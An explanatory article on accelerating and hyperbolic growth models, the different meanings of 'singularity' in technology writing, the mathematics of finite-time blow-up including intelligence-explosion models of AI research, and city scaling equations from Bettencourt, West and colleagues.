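# Accelerating Change in Complexity Economics and Singularity Models

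## Accelerating change, complexity economics and the meanings of "singularity"

Accelerating change, in the study of economies and technologies, means a growth rate that rises over time. The growth rate of a quantity is its change per unit of time divided by the quantity itself. A town of 100,000 people that gains 2,000 in a year grows at 2 percent. At a constant 2 percent, the town doubles about every 35 years, whatever its size. If the rate keeps rising, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

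If its doubling time shrinks fast enough, a quantity can grow without limit in a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, each taking half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into twenty years, so the quantity passes every finite number before year 20, and the rule gives no value for that year or any later one. Researchers have published models of cities, technologies, world population and AI research that behave this way. Since a real economy cannot contain an infinite amount of anything, it remains an open question how far such models describe the world and what happens where they stop applying.

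### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant rate and therefore a constant doubling time. In superexponential growth, the rate keeps rising without limit. Hyperbolic growth is a special case in which a quantity follows a power of 1/(t* − t), where t is the current date and t* is a fixed later date. As t approaches t*, the quantity goes to infinity. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, a date at which the solution of a growth equation, or its slope, becomes infinite, and t* is the blow-up date.

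The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 with a growth rate of 5 percent a year. The exponential quantity keeps that rate, while the superexponential quantity's growth rate doubles every ten years indefinitely. The hyperbolic quantity is 20/(20 − t), and each of its doublings takes half as long as the one before, as in the example above.

| Year | Exponential: level (growth rate) | Superexponential without a blow-up date | Hyperbolic, blow-up date in year 20 |
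|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 (5%) | 1.0 (5%) | 1.0 (5%) |
| 10 | 1.6 (5%) | 2.1 (10%) | 2.0 (10%) |
| 15 | 2.1 (5%) | 3.7 (14%) | 4.0 (20%) |
| 19 | 2.6 (5%) | 7.2 (19%) | 20 (100%) |
| 20 | 2.7 (5%) | 8.7 (20%) | no value |
| 30 | 4.5 (5%) | 156 (40%) | no value |

In year 10 the two accelerating curves are within 3 percent of each other, and both grow at 10 percent a year. The hyperbola goes to infinity in year 20, while the other curve stays finite at every date. An observer in year 10 with imperfect data would have little chance of telling them apart.

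Toby Ord draws the same distinction in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), between "singular" growth, which rises towards a vertical asymptote, and a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but has no such asymptote. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", probably the best-known popular account of accelerating technology, belongs to the neglected class. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes Kurzweil's model in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Knowledge grows in proportion to both itself and the available computing resources, which grow exponentially and independently of knowledge. The growth rate of knowledge therefore rises exponentially, as in the table's middle column, and there is no blow-up date. Sandberg doubts that computing resources grow independently. If the growth of knowledge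 had any positive effect on the supply of computers, Kurzweil's equations would have a finite-time singularity.

### Complexity economics

Models with a blow-up date turn up at the edges of complexity economics, the study of the economy as a system of interacting, adapting agents that need not be in equilibrium. The field goes back to 1987, when ten economists and ten natural scientists spent ten days at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico on the idea that the world economy might be an evolving complex system, as Mealy, Bednar and colleagues recount in their *Introduction* to its latest collective work. (The similarly named indices of "economic complexity" are a different thing: single numbers, usually calculated from a country's exports, that are meant to sum up its productive knowledge, and whose competing recipes Sciarra, Chiarotti and colleagues (2020) compare in *Reconciling contrasting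 views on economic complexity*.)

The economist W. Brian Arthur named complexity economics in 1999. Equilibrium economics looks for prices and actions that are consistent with the pattern they produce, so that nobody has a reason to act differently. In *Complexity economics*, Arthur (2013) instead asks how people react to the pattern and how their reactions then change it. He gives two reasons why this process does not come to rest. The first is uncertainty. An investor in a new technology does not know how well it will work, who else will enter the market or how the government will regulate it, and has no basis for assigning probabilities to any of this. With no optimal move available, the investor can only try out guesses and revise them. The second is technology. Each new device makes further devices possible and creates a need for still others, as computers created a need for data storage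 and programming languages.

An artificial stock market from Santa Fe illustrates the approach. Its investors are computer programs that generate forecasting rules at random, keep those that work and drop the rest. Some programs learn to predict that a rising price will keep rising, and they make this true by acting on it. Others predict that a price too far above a company's earnings will fall. Once the trend-followers have pushed the price high enough, the others sell, the price drops, the trend-followers stop forecasting a rise and the market crashes. When the programs try new rules slowly, they converge on identical forecasts and the market settles into the textbook equilibrium. At a more realistic rate, bubbles and crashes appear. At a still higher rate, the programs cannot adapt usefully to each other.

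A bubble is one case of positive feedback, in which a change causes further change in the same direction. Another is increasing returns, in which a firm, product or region that gets ahead, perhaps by luck, gains further advantage from being ahead. Outcomes then show path dependence, meaning they depend on the order of early events as well as the merits of the alternatives. Arthur's example is the typewriter keyboard. Inventors in the late 1800s could have arranged the keys in more than 10^54 ways, and one arrangement became the standard.

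Positive feedback also drives every model with a blow-up date. In Arthur's scheme, a system with only negative feedbacks (in economics, diminishing returns) converges quickly on equilibrium, while a system with only positive feedbacks "runs away and shows explosive behavior". Arthur is interested in systems with both, where positive feedback builds up a structure, such as a traffic jam or a dominant firm, and negative forces eventually offset it. Runaway growth is the limiting case, which complexity economists did not set out to study.

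Arthur's core theory of how an economy changes contains no finite-time singularity, because such a singularity is a feature of an equation's solution and the theory is a list of steps, with no equations. A new technology appears, displaces older ones, creates needs for supporting technologies and organisations, and becomes a possible component of later inventions; prices readjust; and each step can set off others. Arthur defends this form by comparison with biology. Equations deal well with changing quantities of a given kind of thing, but badly with the arrival of new kinds. The steps can continue without end, but Arthur gives no timetable for them, and an endless sequence finishes by a finite date only if the gaps between steps shrink fast enough. In a table of contrasts with standard theory in *Differences between neoclassical and complexity economics*, Arthur (2021) describes the economy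 as "self-creating, in perpetual novelty", which is compatible with an accelerating, steady or slowing pace.

The 31 chapters of *The Economy as an Evolving Complex System IV*, SFI Press' 2026 volume on complexity economics, cover topics ranging from simulation models at central banks to climate risk, inequality and forecasting technological progress, but no chapter title mentions a singularity.

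The models that do reach infinity come from two related research programmes. One studies city scaling, the regular way in which totals such as wages or patents vary with a city's population. Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues turned that regularity into a growth equation in 2007. The other studies recombination, the making of new technologies out of existing ones. Arthur's *Combinatorial Evolution* treats recombination as a mechanism of evolution in its own right, and other theorists have put it into equations. The singular models in both programmes reduce a whole economy to one or a few totals and let a total's growth depend on its own size. This gives the modeller an equation to solve, but it also removes much of the variety of offsetting forces that prevents runaway growth in Arthur's economies.

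### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers on technology use the word "singularity" for at least three things: an infinite value in an equation, a limit on prediction, and an explosion of machine intelligence.

A singularity in the mathematical sense is a feature of a formula, a point where its value becomes infinite. The best-known example is the hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, which becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is still finite. The word has been used as a metaphor for history for about as long. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

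The idea of the singularity as a limit on prediction comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030, after computers, networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology produced greater-than-human intelligence. He argued that animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. A mind that outdid humans by a similar margin would be as hard for humans to foresee as humans are for animals. The argument does not require any quantity to become infinite. Vinge describes the change as "an exponential runaway", and an exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical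 sense.

Prediction can fail without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a model in which machine ability rises linearly from far below the human level. Observers notice little until it enters the narrow range of human ability, and then they see what looks like a sudden jump. A model by Kay Hamacher doesn't require growth. Supply and demand alternately set price and quantity, and for some supply and demand curves the sequence is chaotic, so a small error in the starting figures grows exponentially until the forecast is useless.

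The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

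The argument implies that machine ability will rise, but not how fast. Suppose each generation of machines designs a better one, but the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. Ability then keeps improving but levels off about 21 percent above its starting point. If the gains and the intervals between generations are constant, ability grows exponentially. For ability to become infinite by a finite date, the gains must stay large enough while the generations follow one another ever faster. Good's premises do not determine which of these cases holds, and much of the later modelling of AI research is an attempt to find out.

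Sandberg's survey uses a finer division, with nine meanings of "singularity". The last column of this table adds how each meaning relates to a blow-up date.

| Meaning in Sandberg's list | What it refers to | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or superexponential growth of technology, with linked economic and social change | Possible |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of the next | Possible |
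| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Possible |
| Emergence of superintelligence | The creation of smarter-than-human intelligence | Not needed |
| Prediction horizon | A change so rapid or so strange that nobody can see past it | Not needed |
| Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organisation | Not needed |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Present in the models Sandberg cites |
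| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it starts to slow | Excluded |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time | Required |

In Sandberg's view, the main groups of meanings are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. Few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible. The name has still led critics to assume that every technological singularity involves a mathematical one, and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a curve that fits a hyperbola as evidence for superhuman machines. Even a convincing case for such machines does not give a date at which any equation goes to infinity.

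City scaling models fall under the "complexity disaster" meaning of "singularity". Theorists who use the term this way take the date when a modelled city or economy becomes infinite as a sign that some other behaviour must set in before then.

### Stagnation and collapse

The literature mostly discusses two candidates for that other behaviour, stagnation and collapse. Stagnation is growth that slows towards zero without losing the level already reached, while collapse is a large and lasting fall in that level. For example, an economy whose output climbs to 100 and stays there has stagnated, but if output then drops to 40 and remains near 40 for generations, the economy has collapsed. A recession is neither, because the fall is small or brief. A slowdown from 5 percent growth to 1 percent is also neither, because output still doubles about every 70 years.

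In Vinge's sketch of a world without a singularity, computer hardware becomes very powerful, but engineers fail to automate the design work needed for further progress. Performance curves level off, and people look back on the period as a golden age and the end of progress.

The hyperbola in the table neither flattens nor falls as year 20 approaches, and it has no value at year 20. Anyone who forecasts stagnation or collapse from accelerating growth must therefore add either a term in the equations or a judgement about what a blow-up date means. Sandberg applies the logistic equation to a world with a finite stock of discoverable facts. Growth in that equation slows as knowledge nears its ceiling, so stagnation follows from the mathematics. In Rein Taagepera's 1979 model of population, technology and resources, depletion can halt population growth and probably reverse it. The physicists Anders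 Johansen and Didier Sornette relied instead on a judgement about the blow-up date. In 2001 they fitted curves with such a date to population, output and financial data, and concluded that the present era must end and that humanity might well pass to "a qualitatively new level", which was their own interpretation and not a result of the fitted curves.

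## How a growth equation reaches infinity, and what "undefined" means

Many models of cities, populations and AI research reach infinity through the same equation, dA/dt = kA^(1+ε). Here A is the level of some quantity, dA/dt is its slope (the amount added per unit of time) and k is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = kA^ε, so the feedback exponent ε measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the level. When ε = 0, the growth rate stays at k and growth is exponential. Each time the level doubles, the growth rate rises by 41 percent if ε = 0.5 and doubles if ε = 1. When ε is negative, the growth rate falls as the level rises, and growth is slower than exponential.

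A positive ε can come from ordinary assumptions. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, start from the logistic equation but let its ceiling rise with the population, because people invent tools, farming and fertilisers. If the ceiling rises more than proportionally with the population, the term that slows growth becomes negligible, leaving the equation above.

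### Solving the power-law equation

The solution takes four steps.

1. Put everything that involves A on one side: dA/A^(1+ε) = k dt.
2. Add up both sides from the start, when the level is A0, to date t, when it is A: (A0^(−ε) − A^(−ε))/ε = kt.
3. Multiply by εA0^ε, and write g0 for the starting growth rate kA0^ε: 1 − (A0/A)^ε = εg0t.
4. Solve for A: A = A0/(1 − εg0t)^(1/ε).

The bracket in the last line shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the blow-up date, t* = 1/(εg0). The level is A0[t*/(t* − t)]^(1/ε), which is hyperbolic growth.

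The blow-up is easier to see in the inverse of the growth rate, 1/g, which is 50 years at 2 percent annual growth. Under the power-law equation, 1/g falls by ε years each year, so it reaches zero after 1/(εg0) years. If the starting growth rate g0 is 2 percent, the blow-up is 50 years away at ε = 1 and 100 years away at ε = 0.5.

| Year | ε = 0 (exponential) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) |
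| 25 | 1.6 (2%) | 1.8 (2.7%) | 2.0 (4%) |
| 49 | 2.7 (2%) | 3.8 (3.9%) | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 2.7 (2%) | 4.0 (4%) | no value |
| 90 | 6.0 (2%) | 100 (20%) | no value |
| 99 | 7.2 (2%) | 10,000 (200%) | no value |
| 100 | 7.4 (2%) | no value | no value |

Any positive ε produces a blow-up date, as Johansen and Sornette point out, but the date can be too remote to matter in practice. At ε = 0.001, it is 50,000 years away. After a century, the quantity is 7.40 times its starting level, compared with 7.39 times under exponential growth.

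The date therefore depends heavily on ε, which is much harder to measure than the current growth rate. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) models the growth rate of machine intelligence as proportional to the intelligence of whoever does the engineering. Growth is exponential while humans do the engineering. Once machines match humans, they take over the engineering and ε jumps from 0 to 1. The paper uses processor performance, doubling every 18 months, as a stand-in for machine intelligence. That is a growth rate of 46 percent a year, so the model reaches infinity 1/0.46, or about 2.2, years after machines take over.

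Kendiukhov offers these figures only as an illustration. With other exponents, the time to reach infinity can be anywhere from almost zero to arbitrarily long, and if the growth rate depends only on the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence never reaches infinity. We cannot tell which case is correct from the growth observed today, because each case can reproduce it with some value of k.

Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, use only arithmetic to reach a finite-time singularity. A population of two, growing at 2 percent a year, doubles in 34.65 years. The growth rate doubles each time the population does, so the second doubling takes 17.33 years and the third 8.66. After nine doublings, 69.16 years have passed, the population is 1,024 and its growth rate is 1,024 percent. The infinitely many remaining doublings all happen in the next seven weeks. The total time is 34.65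 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 34.65 × 2, or 69.3 years. Sornette and Cauwels compare the sum to Zeno's paradox of the arrow, which must cover half the remaining distance infinitely many times, yet still arrives.

In this example, as in the smooth equation with ε = 1, the growth rate doubles when the level doubles. The smooth equation reaches infinity sooner, after 50 years instead of 69.3, because its growth rate starts to rise at once, so the first doubling takes only 25 years. In the stepwise version, the growth rate stays at 2 percent until the first doubling is complete.

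Anyone who states the starting pace as a doubling time can make the same mistake. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use a doubling time of 4.5 months and ε = 0.39 as an illustration. If the 4.5 months only expresses the starting growth rate, the first doubling takes 3.94 months and the blow-up date is 16.65 months away. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the blow-up date is 19 months away.

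### Testing other growth laws

Modellers choose a power of A largely because it is convenient, and real feedback need not follow one. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore allows any rule that makes the slope depend on the level, written dA/dt = f(A). Where the slope is f(A), climbing a small distance dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the blow-up date:

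t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity.

A quantity x that grows according to dx/dt = f(x) passes every finite number before some date t* if f(x) stays positive and the integral of 1/f(x) from the starting level to infinity is finite. There is no blow-up date if the integral is infinite, or if f(x) falls to zero at some level, because growth then stalls there. This test is called the Osgood condition.

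Doubling times show how the test works. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many doublings take forever. Under the power-law equation, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many take a finite total time.

Ord's counterexample, f(A) = A log A, falls between these cases. The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is superexponential, but the doublings shorten too slowly for A to reach infinity in finite time. Suppose the growth rate is 2 percent times log A, and A starts at the level where its natural logarithm is 1. The first doubling takes 26 years, the tenth 4.6 years and the hundredth half a year. Later doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. The logarithm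 of A grows exponentially, so A is an exponential of an exponential, which becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

The table gives the long-run behaviour that Ord derives for several growth laws, leaving out constants.

| Slope f(A) | Level over time | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(t* − t)^1000 | Yes |
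| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

A curve can reach infinity at a finite date without being a hyperbola. As that date approaches, the solution of dA/dt = A (log A)² grows faster than any hyperbola, while the solution of dA/dt = e^A grows more slowly than any hyperbola.

Ord thinks A log A could describe something real. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because researchers learn a little from one another, their total contribution is proportional to A log A. Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred this form for the same reason, and because infinite knowledge seemed hard to get from a finite world. Ord concedes that these equations leave only a narrow range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Growth could easily fall out of that range if ideas become harder to find or researchers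 duplicate each other's work.

The integral in this test runs to infinity, so measurements over a finite range cannot settle whether it converges. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on indefinitely, its level after t months would be about e^(0.05t²) times the starting level, which is finite at every t. Many people who saw only the first three months would suspect a hyperbola.

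The same condition holds when growth is random. In the main model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive one at a time at random moments, and arrive more often the higher the level. The level is certain to reach infinity in finite time if ε is above zero, and cannot do so otherwise. This is true whatever the sizes of the improvements, as long as they are positive and drawn independently from the same distribution.

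### Steps, delays and generation time

An equation for dA/dt assumes that every gain feeds back into growth immediately, but real feedback takes time. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from a loudspeaker to a microphone 30 metres away, so the feedback howl gets louder in steps. Ord calls the time for one trip round a loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

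The equation with ε = 1 and a starting growth rate of 2 percent illustrates the effect of generation time if the feedback acts only once a year. Each year's increase then depends only on the quantity's level at the start of that year.

| Year | Continuous feedback | Annual feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 49 | 50 | 14 |
| 50 | no value | 18 |
| 55 | no value | 575 |
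| 60 | no value | 1.8 × 10^36 |

The annual version is still finite at year 50. It grows very fast after that, but it never reaches infinity, because by any date it has taken only finitely many steps and each has added a finite amount. This is true for any f, however fast it rises. In the continuous version, the gains compound infinitely many times before t*. The two versions stay close for decades. A continuous equation is a good approximation as long as each trip round the loop changes the level only slightly, which is no longer true near the blow-up date.

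Growth in discrete steps can still reach a singularity. In Sornette and Cauwels's example, each step is a doubling that takes half as long as the one before. In Ord's general treatment, growth in steps has a blow-up date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the level grows beyond every bound. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on have a finite total, but generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do not, even though they also approach zero.

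The amount A gains on each trip round the loop hardly affects whether it reaches infinity in finite time. If generation times shrink as 1/n, where n counts the trips, there is no singularity even when each trip multiplies A by 2^A. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, A reaches infinity in finite time even when each trip adds only 1/n.

For the same reason, a shrinking doubling time is not enough to reach infinity in finite time. In the annual example, the loop still takes a year, even though the quantity doubles about 57 times between years 59 and 60, an average of once every six days, and the average doubling time halves again the next year.

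The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop in which each cycle is shorter than the last. If AI systems took over the job of doubling computing speed, each doubling would also double their own speed. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, with a singularity after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI research take seconds, such as rewriting the software around a fixed model, but they improve only a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades.

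Li and colleagues prove a related result about delay. In their equation for AI research, new ideas depend on how hard they are to find and on the effective workforce. The difficulty depends on the current state of the software, but the workforce depends on its state some time D earlier, because a new system takes time to deploy. For any D above zero, however small, A stays finite at every date.

The proof proceeds one interval at a time. During the first interval of length D, the workforce depends only on software that existed before the start, so it is known and finite, and A can rise only by a finite amount. The workforce in the second interval is therefore also finite, and the same argument applies to each later interval. When D = 0, there is no first interval to start from, and A again reaches infinity at a finite date whenever ε is positive.

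Growth with a delay D can still be extreme. Returns to research, r, are the ratio of the gains from extra research labour to the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r every D. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, a value that Li and colleagues use only as an illustration, A eventually squares about every 6.4 months.

The theorem holds for any value of r, and Li and colleagues show that a random version of the delayed model also stays finite. The theorem does not cover systems in which part of the feedback acts without delay. An undelayed loop with ε above zero would make the system reach infinity at a finite date, and by Ord's argument, so would a delay that shrinks fast enough.

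### Four claims about the blow-up date

The statement that "the rate of change becomes undefined" at a singularity blurs together four different claims.

The level can become infinite. In every hyperbola above, it does so at the same moment as the slope and the growth rate.

The level can also stay finite while its slope becomes infinite. It then follows A + B(t* − t)^m, where A is now a constant, B is negative for a rising quantity and m lies between 0 and 1. For example, if A = 100, B = −8, m = 0.5 and the blow-up date is year 100, the quantity is 20 in year 0, 60 in year 75, 92 in year 99 and 100 in year 100. It rises at 0.4 a year at the start, 4 a year in year 99 and 40 a year about four days before the end, and the slope then grows without limit.

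Johansen and Sornette give the example p = e^(tp), in which the level p depends on itself and on the date t. The level rises from 1 to about 2.72 at t ≈ 0.37, where the slope becomes infinite. Whether the level or only the slope becomes infinite affects what a real system could do. A finite planet rules out an infinite population, but not one that approaches a finite level ever more steeply. Such a population still could not change infinitely fast.

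The claim that no solution exists after t* is literally true for p = e^(tp), because no real number p satisfies the equation at any date after 0.37.

The hyperbolas need more care because their formulas still produce numbers after t*. At ε = 1 and a starting growth rate of 2 percent, the formula 50/(50 − t) gives −5 in year 60, a negative population. At ε = 0.5, the formula gives 100 in year 110 and falls from there, although the equation requires the quantity to rise. In neither case does the part after t* continue the original curve. The starting level and the growth equation determine the quantity only up to t*.

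The remaining claim, that prediction fails, is about what forecasters can know. Anyone who knows ε and g0 can calculate every value of the solution before t*. In the random model of Li and colleagues, the date itself is uncertain, but they can still calculate its probability distribution. Prediction can fail without any blow-up date, as in Hamacher's chaotic market or Vinge's argument about minds greater than ours.

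"The rate of change becomes undefined" can correctly mean that the slope has no finite value at t*, whether or not the level is finite there, or that the model has no slope after t* because it has no level then. At every moment before t*, the rate is finite. In the example with ε = 1, it is 1,000 percent a year five weeks before t*.

The phrase is wrong as a description of unpredictability or of superexponential growth without a blow-up date, such as A log A or the annual steps above, where the rate is finite at every date. It always refers to the rate in a model, so the world's population still had a definite rate of change the day after von Foerster's hyperbola became infinite.

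Whether something becomes infinite can also depend on the choice of measure. Taking the logarithm of a quantity changes how fast it appears to grow but does not change the blow-up date, because the logarithm also grows without bound. Other changes of measure remove the singularity. In Ord's example, engineers track the average time a system runs between failures. If failures became rarer and then stopped on a certain date, that average would go to infinity, while the percentage of tasks done correctly would reach 100.

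Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where the first published solution contained a singularity that physicists later showed to be an artefact of the coordinates. An infinite average time between failures on a narrow set of tasks would not be paradoxical or imply infinite intelligence.

### Why most authors read t* as the limit of the model

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects the modelled quantity to become infinite. Most expect the equation to stop matching reality before t*, much as an exponential fits the early spread of a population but fails once space runs short.

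A model can fail in this way and still be useful. Suppose a quantity follows the curve with ε = 1 until it has grown a thousandfold, and then departs from it. The equation would have been right for all but the last 18 days of the 50 years. Hyperbolic growth passes through a huge range of levels near the end, so the equation may describe most of the growth well but the last few dates poorly. Ord compares this to physics, where a singularity in a model is often a useful sign that something the model leaves out must take over.

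Johansen and Sornette hold that singularities are always idealisations, which never occur in nature but signal a coming change of regime. Their example is Euler's disk, a coin spinning on a table. In the ideal equations, the coin turns infinitely many times in a finite period as it settles. A real coin speeds up in the same way until friction stops it abruptly. They explain the slowing of world population growth since 1970 as a similar rounding-off of a singularity that their fits place around 2052. However, almost any slowdown could be explained this way. The physics of the coin provides independent evidence for the friction, whereas a slowing population may never have been on a singular path.

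Kendiukhov gives a more practical reason for using an infinity that nobody can reach. People disagree about how capable a machine must be before a technological singularity has occurred, but a curve that goes to infinity passes every threshold anyone could propose, so the blow-up date would be the latest possible date for all of them. This holds only for thresholds within the range where the equation is valid, and nobody knows how far that range extends.

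GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), the summary of a working paper by Chan and colleagues, describes years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The equation in the working paper reaches infinity if returns to research are above 1. Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

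Sornette and Cauwels treat the point where a growth model stops having a solution as its most informative part, because it marks the end of a kind of growth that cannot last. They use it to look for the ends of financial bubbles. They write that economists automatically discard models with such a finite-time singularity, because a proper theory is supposed to have a solution at every date.

Their inference is partly valid, because a real quantity that has been following such a curve must leave it by t*. But the equation does not determine what happens next. One of their charts could easily mislead a reader about this, because the curve climbs to a singularity at time step 100 and then drops to zero, which looks like a crash. Sornette and Cauwels set the value to zero themselves, because the model gives no value after the singularity.

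## City growth and the shrinking time between innovations

On average, people in large cities earn more, file more patents and suffer more crime than people in small ones. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Bettencourt, Lobo, the physicist Geoffrey West and two colleagues measured these differences and used them to write an equation for how a city grows. Above a certain size, a city that follows the equation grows faster the larger it gets and reaches an infinite population at a finite date. They concluded that such a city needs major innovations at ever shorter intervals to avoid stagnation or collapse.

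### How city totals vary with population

Bettencourt and colleagues collected data on wages, patents, crime, roads, power lines and much else for whole national systems of cities, mostly in the United States and the rest in China and Europe. They defined a city as a single labour market, made up of an urban core and the surrounding districts that send a substantial share of their residents to work there, rather than by its legal limits. These units are metropolitan statistical areas in the United States, larger urban zones in the European Union and urban administrative units in China.

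For each quantity they fitted the formula Y = Y0N^β, where Y is the city-wide total, N is the population, Y0 is a constant and β is the scaling exponent. On logarithmic axes the formula is a straight line with slope β. The amount per person rises with city size if β is above 1, stays the same if β is 1, and falls if β is below 1.

| Quantity | Cities | Scaling exponent (95% interval) | Amount per person in a city twice as large |
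|---|---|---|---|
| Private research jobs | 266 US, 2002 | 1.34 (1.29–1.39) | 27% more |
| New patents | 331 US, 2001 | 1.27 (1.25–1.29) | 21% more |
| Serious crimes | 287 US, 2003 | 1.16 (1.11–1.18) | 12% more |
| Total wages | 361 US, 2002 | 1.12 (1.09–1.13) | 9% more |
| Housing | 316 US, 1990 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) | The same |
| Road surface | 29 German, 2002 | 0.83 (0.74–0.92) | 11% less |
| Petrol stations | 318 US, 2001 | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | 15% less |

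Bettencourt and colleagues sorted the exponents into three groups. Wealth, invention, crime and infectious disease have exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3, which they attribute to people meeting and influencing one another more in larger cities. Individual needs such as jobs, homes and household water have exponents near 1. Infrastructure has exponents near 0.8, because more people share each road and cable.

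Population accounts for 96 percent of the variation in total wages among the US cities, but total wages would track population closely even if wages per person had nothing to do with city size, because big cities have more workers. The evidence that city size affects wages per person is the small gap between the scaling exponent, 1.12, and 1.

### The growth equation

The step from comparing cities to modelling the growth of one city begins with a budget. A city has an income of Y a year. Maintaining one resident costs R a year, and adding one resident costs E once. If the city spends its whole income on these two things, then

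Y0N^β = RN + E dN/dt,

and therefore

dN/dt = (Y0/E)N^β − (R/E)N.

West had earlier helped to apply an equation of this form to animals, whose metabolism pays for maintaining old cells and making new ones.

The city's growth rate is (R/E)(q − 1), where q = Y0N^(β−1)/R is the ratio of income to maintenance, so the city grows if q is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Bettencourt and colleagues interpret E/R as the time an average person takes to become productive, roughly 20 years. With that value, a city whose income is twice its maintenance costs grows at 5 percent a year.

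The table shows four cities that each start with a million people and have E/R = 20 years. Income starts at twice maintenance in the first three and at 90 percent of maintenance in the last.

| Year | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.15 | β = 1.15, income below maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0m (5%) | 1.0m (5%) | 1.0m (5%) | 1.0m (−0.5%) |
| 25 | 2.7m (3.2%) | 3.5m (5%) | 4.7m (7.6%) | 0.87m (−0.6%) |
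| 50 | 5.3m (2.2%) | 12m (5%) | 57m (13%) | 0.74m (−0.7%) |
| 75 | 8.3m (1.5%) | 43m (5%) | 11,800m (36%) | 0.62m (−0.8%) |
| 100 | 11.6m (1.1%) | 148m (5%) | no value | 0.49m (−1.0%) |

With β below 1, income per person falls as the city grows, until it only just covers maintenance. Growth then stops, in this example at 32 million people. With β = 1, income per person stays constant and growth is exponential. With β above 1, each new resident raises everyone's income, which increases the surplus for further growth. The third city passes 8 billion people, about the population of the world, in year 74 and reaches an infinite population in year 92. The fourth city has the same exponent, but its income doesn't cover maintenance. As the city shrinks, income per person falls further, and the city's rate of decline approaches 5 percent a year.

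The border between growth and decline lies where q = 1, at a population of (R/Y0)^(1/(β−1)). When β is above 1, a city must be larger than this to grow. Bettencourt and colleagues print the inequality backwards where they introduce the two cases, which would mean that small cities grow without bound and large ones collapse, but they print it correctly a paragraph later. Their formula for the blow-up date confirms the second version, because it contains the logarithm of 1 − (R/Y0)N^(1−β), which is defined only if N is above the threshold.

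To find the blow-up date, replace N with u = N^(1−β). This turns the growth equation into a linear one, whose solution falls to zero at a definite date. Since β is above 1, N is infinite when u is zero. Counted from a starting date at which the income ratio is q, the result is

t* = −[E/((β − 1)R)] ln(1 − 1/q).

For the third city, E/((β − 1)R) is 20/0.15, or 133 years. Multiplying this by −ln(1 − 1/2), which is 0.693, puts the blow-up date 92 years away. In a city twice as large with the same Y0, R and E, income is 2.22 times maintenance, and the blow-up date is 80 years away.

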